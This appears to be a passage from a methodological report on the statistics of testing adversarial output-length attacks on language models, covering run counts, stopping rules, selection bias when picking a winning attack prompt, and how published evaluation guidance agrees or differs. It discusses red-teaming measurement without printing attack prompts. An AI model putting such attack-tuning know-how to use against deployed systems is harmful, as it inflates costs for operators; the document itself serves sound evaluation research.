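*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* recommends starting with a pilot of two or three runs per item. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured repeated attempts at coding problems and found that repetition could narrow the interval around a model's score by at most 23%, or 14% for the median model. The variance formula for items and runs explains why there is a ceiling. Going from one run per item to infinitely many narrows the interval by

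1 − √(between-item share of the variance)

When the between-item share of the variance is 59%, more runs can narrow the interval for new questions by at most 23%. For attack F, the share is about 98%, so more runs could narrow the interval by only about 1%.

More runs do help if the aim is to measure these four prompts precisely, especially for the prompts whose results vary most. In the data above, F2 and F3 have standard deviations of 2,215 and 2,977 tokens. Suppose the tester treats those runs as a pilot and can do 40 more.

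| New runs for F1, F2, F3 and F4 | Expected standard error of F's mean |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 and 10 | 293 |
| 5, 13, 17 and 5 | 237 |

Reaching 237 tokens with an even split would take about 61 runs. The second plan divides 30 runs between F2 and F3 in proportion to their standard deviations. It gives the other two items five runs each, because a small pilot can easily miss an occasional long reply. F1's lack of variation has a different cause, and a few runs with a higher cap would be more useful for it than many with the old cap.

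Unequal run counts are a problem for the relative error bound, because a range from 17 runs is usually wider than one from five. The tester can calculate every item's half-range from its first five new runs and use the rest only for the means and standard deviations.

#### Fixing the stopping rule

Letting early results determine the number of runs can bias the reported average, even if the tester follows the rule faithfully. For example, the item described earlier produces replies of 2,000 tokens 95% of the time and 20,000 tokens otherwise, so its true mean is 2,900. If the tester runs it three times, stops if all three lengths agree, and otherwise adds seven runs and averages all ten, the expected result is only about 2,360 tokens. This happens because the tester keeps the low average when all three replies are short, but dilutes the high average with seven more runs when only some of them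 are long.

The simplest solution is to use the pilot only to decide the number of runs for each item, write that number down, and report only the new runs. This wastes the pilot data but removes the bias.

Checking a comparison repeatedly also raises the chance of finding a false difference. If two attacks are equally strong and the tester computes a 95% interval for their difference after each of five equal batches, using all the runs so far, the chance that at least one interval excludes zero is about 14%, rather than 5%. A tester who wants to stop early needs to fix the schedule of checks beforehand and use a wider interval at each one.

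### Why the winning prompt needs fresh runs

Testers often try several candidate prompts and report the best. If they report results from the same runs they used to choose it, those results will be too high, because the prompt came out best partly through lucky sampling.

Suppose ten candidates are equally good. Each one's reply lengths are normally distributed, with a mean of 10,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 3,000. In a separate test, where each run is judged a success or failure, each candidate has a 30% chance of success per run. The table shows the average result a tester would report for the winner of each test.

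| Runs used | Winner's mean length | Winner's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per candidate | 14,600 | 97% |
| 5 per candidate | 12,100 | 62% |
| 20 per candidate | 11,000 | 46% |
| New runs of the winner only | 10,000 | 30% |

With five runs per candidate, the reported success rate is twice the true one, and even 20 runs each leave a large error. Rerunning the chosen prompt with new seeds removes this error, provided the tester reports the new result whatever it is. Picking the steadiest of several prompts causes a similar error, but as an underestimate, because the chosen prompt's half-range will usually be too small.

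A second kind of selection occurs when a tester adjusts an attack's general wording until it works on a particular set of requests. The wording may then work less well on others. Detecting this requires new requests, because new runs on the same requests do not correct for it. *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, calls tuning and reporting on the same data "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in drawing out a model's abilities. It suggests using two to five items for exploration, then 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result.

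Those proportions are a rule of thumb and would suit many attack tests badly. With 100 requests, they would leave only 20 to 30 for the final result, well below the 50 or so that *GYROval* cites. The network itself notes that the absolute number of items matters more than the percentage, so a tester with 100 requests could reasonably tune on 30 and report on the other 70.

### Where published guidance agrees

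The most consistent advice is to calculate uncertainty from items and never to treat repeated runs as new items. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that readers rarely notice this mistake because pooling the runs leaves the average unchanged and only narrows the uncertainty interval.

The size of the error varies. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) tested models on 15 tasks with five attempts at each, and found that intervals computed over attempts were about 1.5 times too narrow. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, cites earlier work in which the correct standard error could be more than three times the usual one. A formula that *GYROval* takes from survey research helps reconcile these figures. For k runs per item and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same item, the standard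 error should be larger by a factor of about

√(1 + ρ × (k − 1))

With five runs, a correlation of 0.31 gives a factor of 1.5, and even a perfect correlation gives only 2.2. A factor above three needs more than nine runs per item. (The formula assumes many items. With only four, as in the worked example, the factor can be slightly larger.)

Pooling can also make an interval too wide. For attack F, pooling all 20 runs gives a standard error of 2,710 tokens. The standard error is 415 tokens if the aim is to describe these four prompts, and 6,751 if the aim is to describe similar prompts in general. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report*, which summarizes a February 2026 publication on statistical models, also gives different intervals for these two aims. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* found that pooling overstated or understated the uncertainty by a factor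 of about two.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that the standard methods, including paired differences, compare only two models at a time, and extends them to larger groups. Comparing several attacks raises the same problem. Ten attacks make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally strong, separate 95% intervals for each pair would still show about two false differences on average.

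### Where it differs

Sources agree less on whether repeated runs are optional. The network recommends several runs per item, with the number depending on the budget, but sets no minimum. In January 2026, NIST released a draft guide to automated tests, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers object that the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement and use five per task in their own work.

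The disagreement comes from different aims. Running each of many items once can give a precise average, but the Princeton researchers want to know whether a model always fails on the same tasks or on different ones each time. They also ask for the variance of each task and for worst-case results, while the draft suggests only that testers consider reporting results for individual items. A report on attack stability shares the researchers' aim, so it needs repeated runs.

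None of this guidance was written for output-length attacks. The network's document excludes adversarial testing, and its list of generation settings covers temperature, top-p, top-k and reasoning effort, but not the token cap. Omitting the cap may do little harm in a multiple-choice test, but in a study of reply length it can reverse the result, as it does for attack F.

Chouldechova and colleagues write specifically about attacks, but they focus more on whether two success rates measure the same thing than on how precisely a study measures each one. They found that many papers define attack success rate ambiguously and that the published code often leaves out the calculation. They also warn that later researchers often can't correct a faulty comparison unless the original team logged its data in great detail. The existing data they tried to reanalyze for their own study was not detailed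 enough, so they had to run new experiments.
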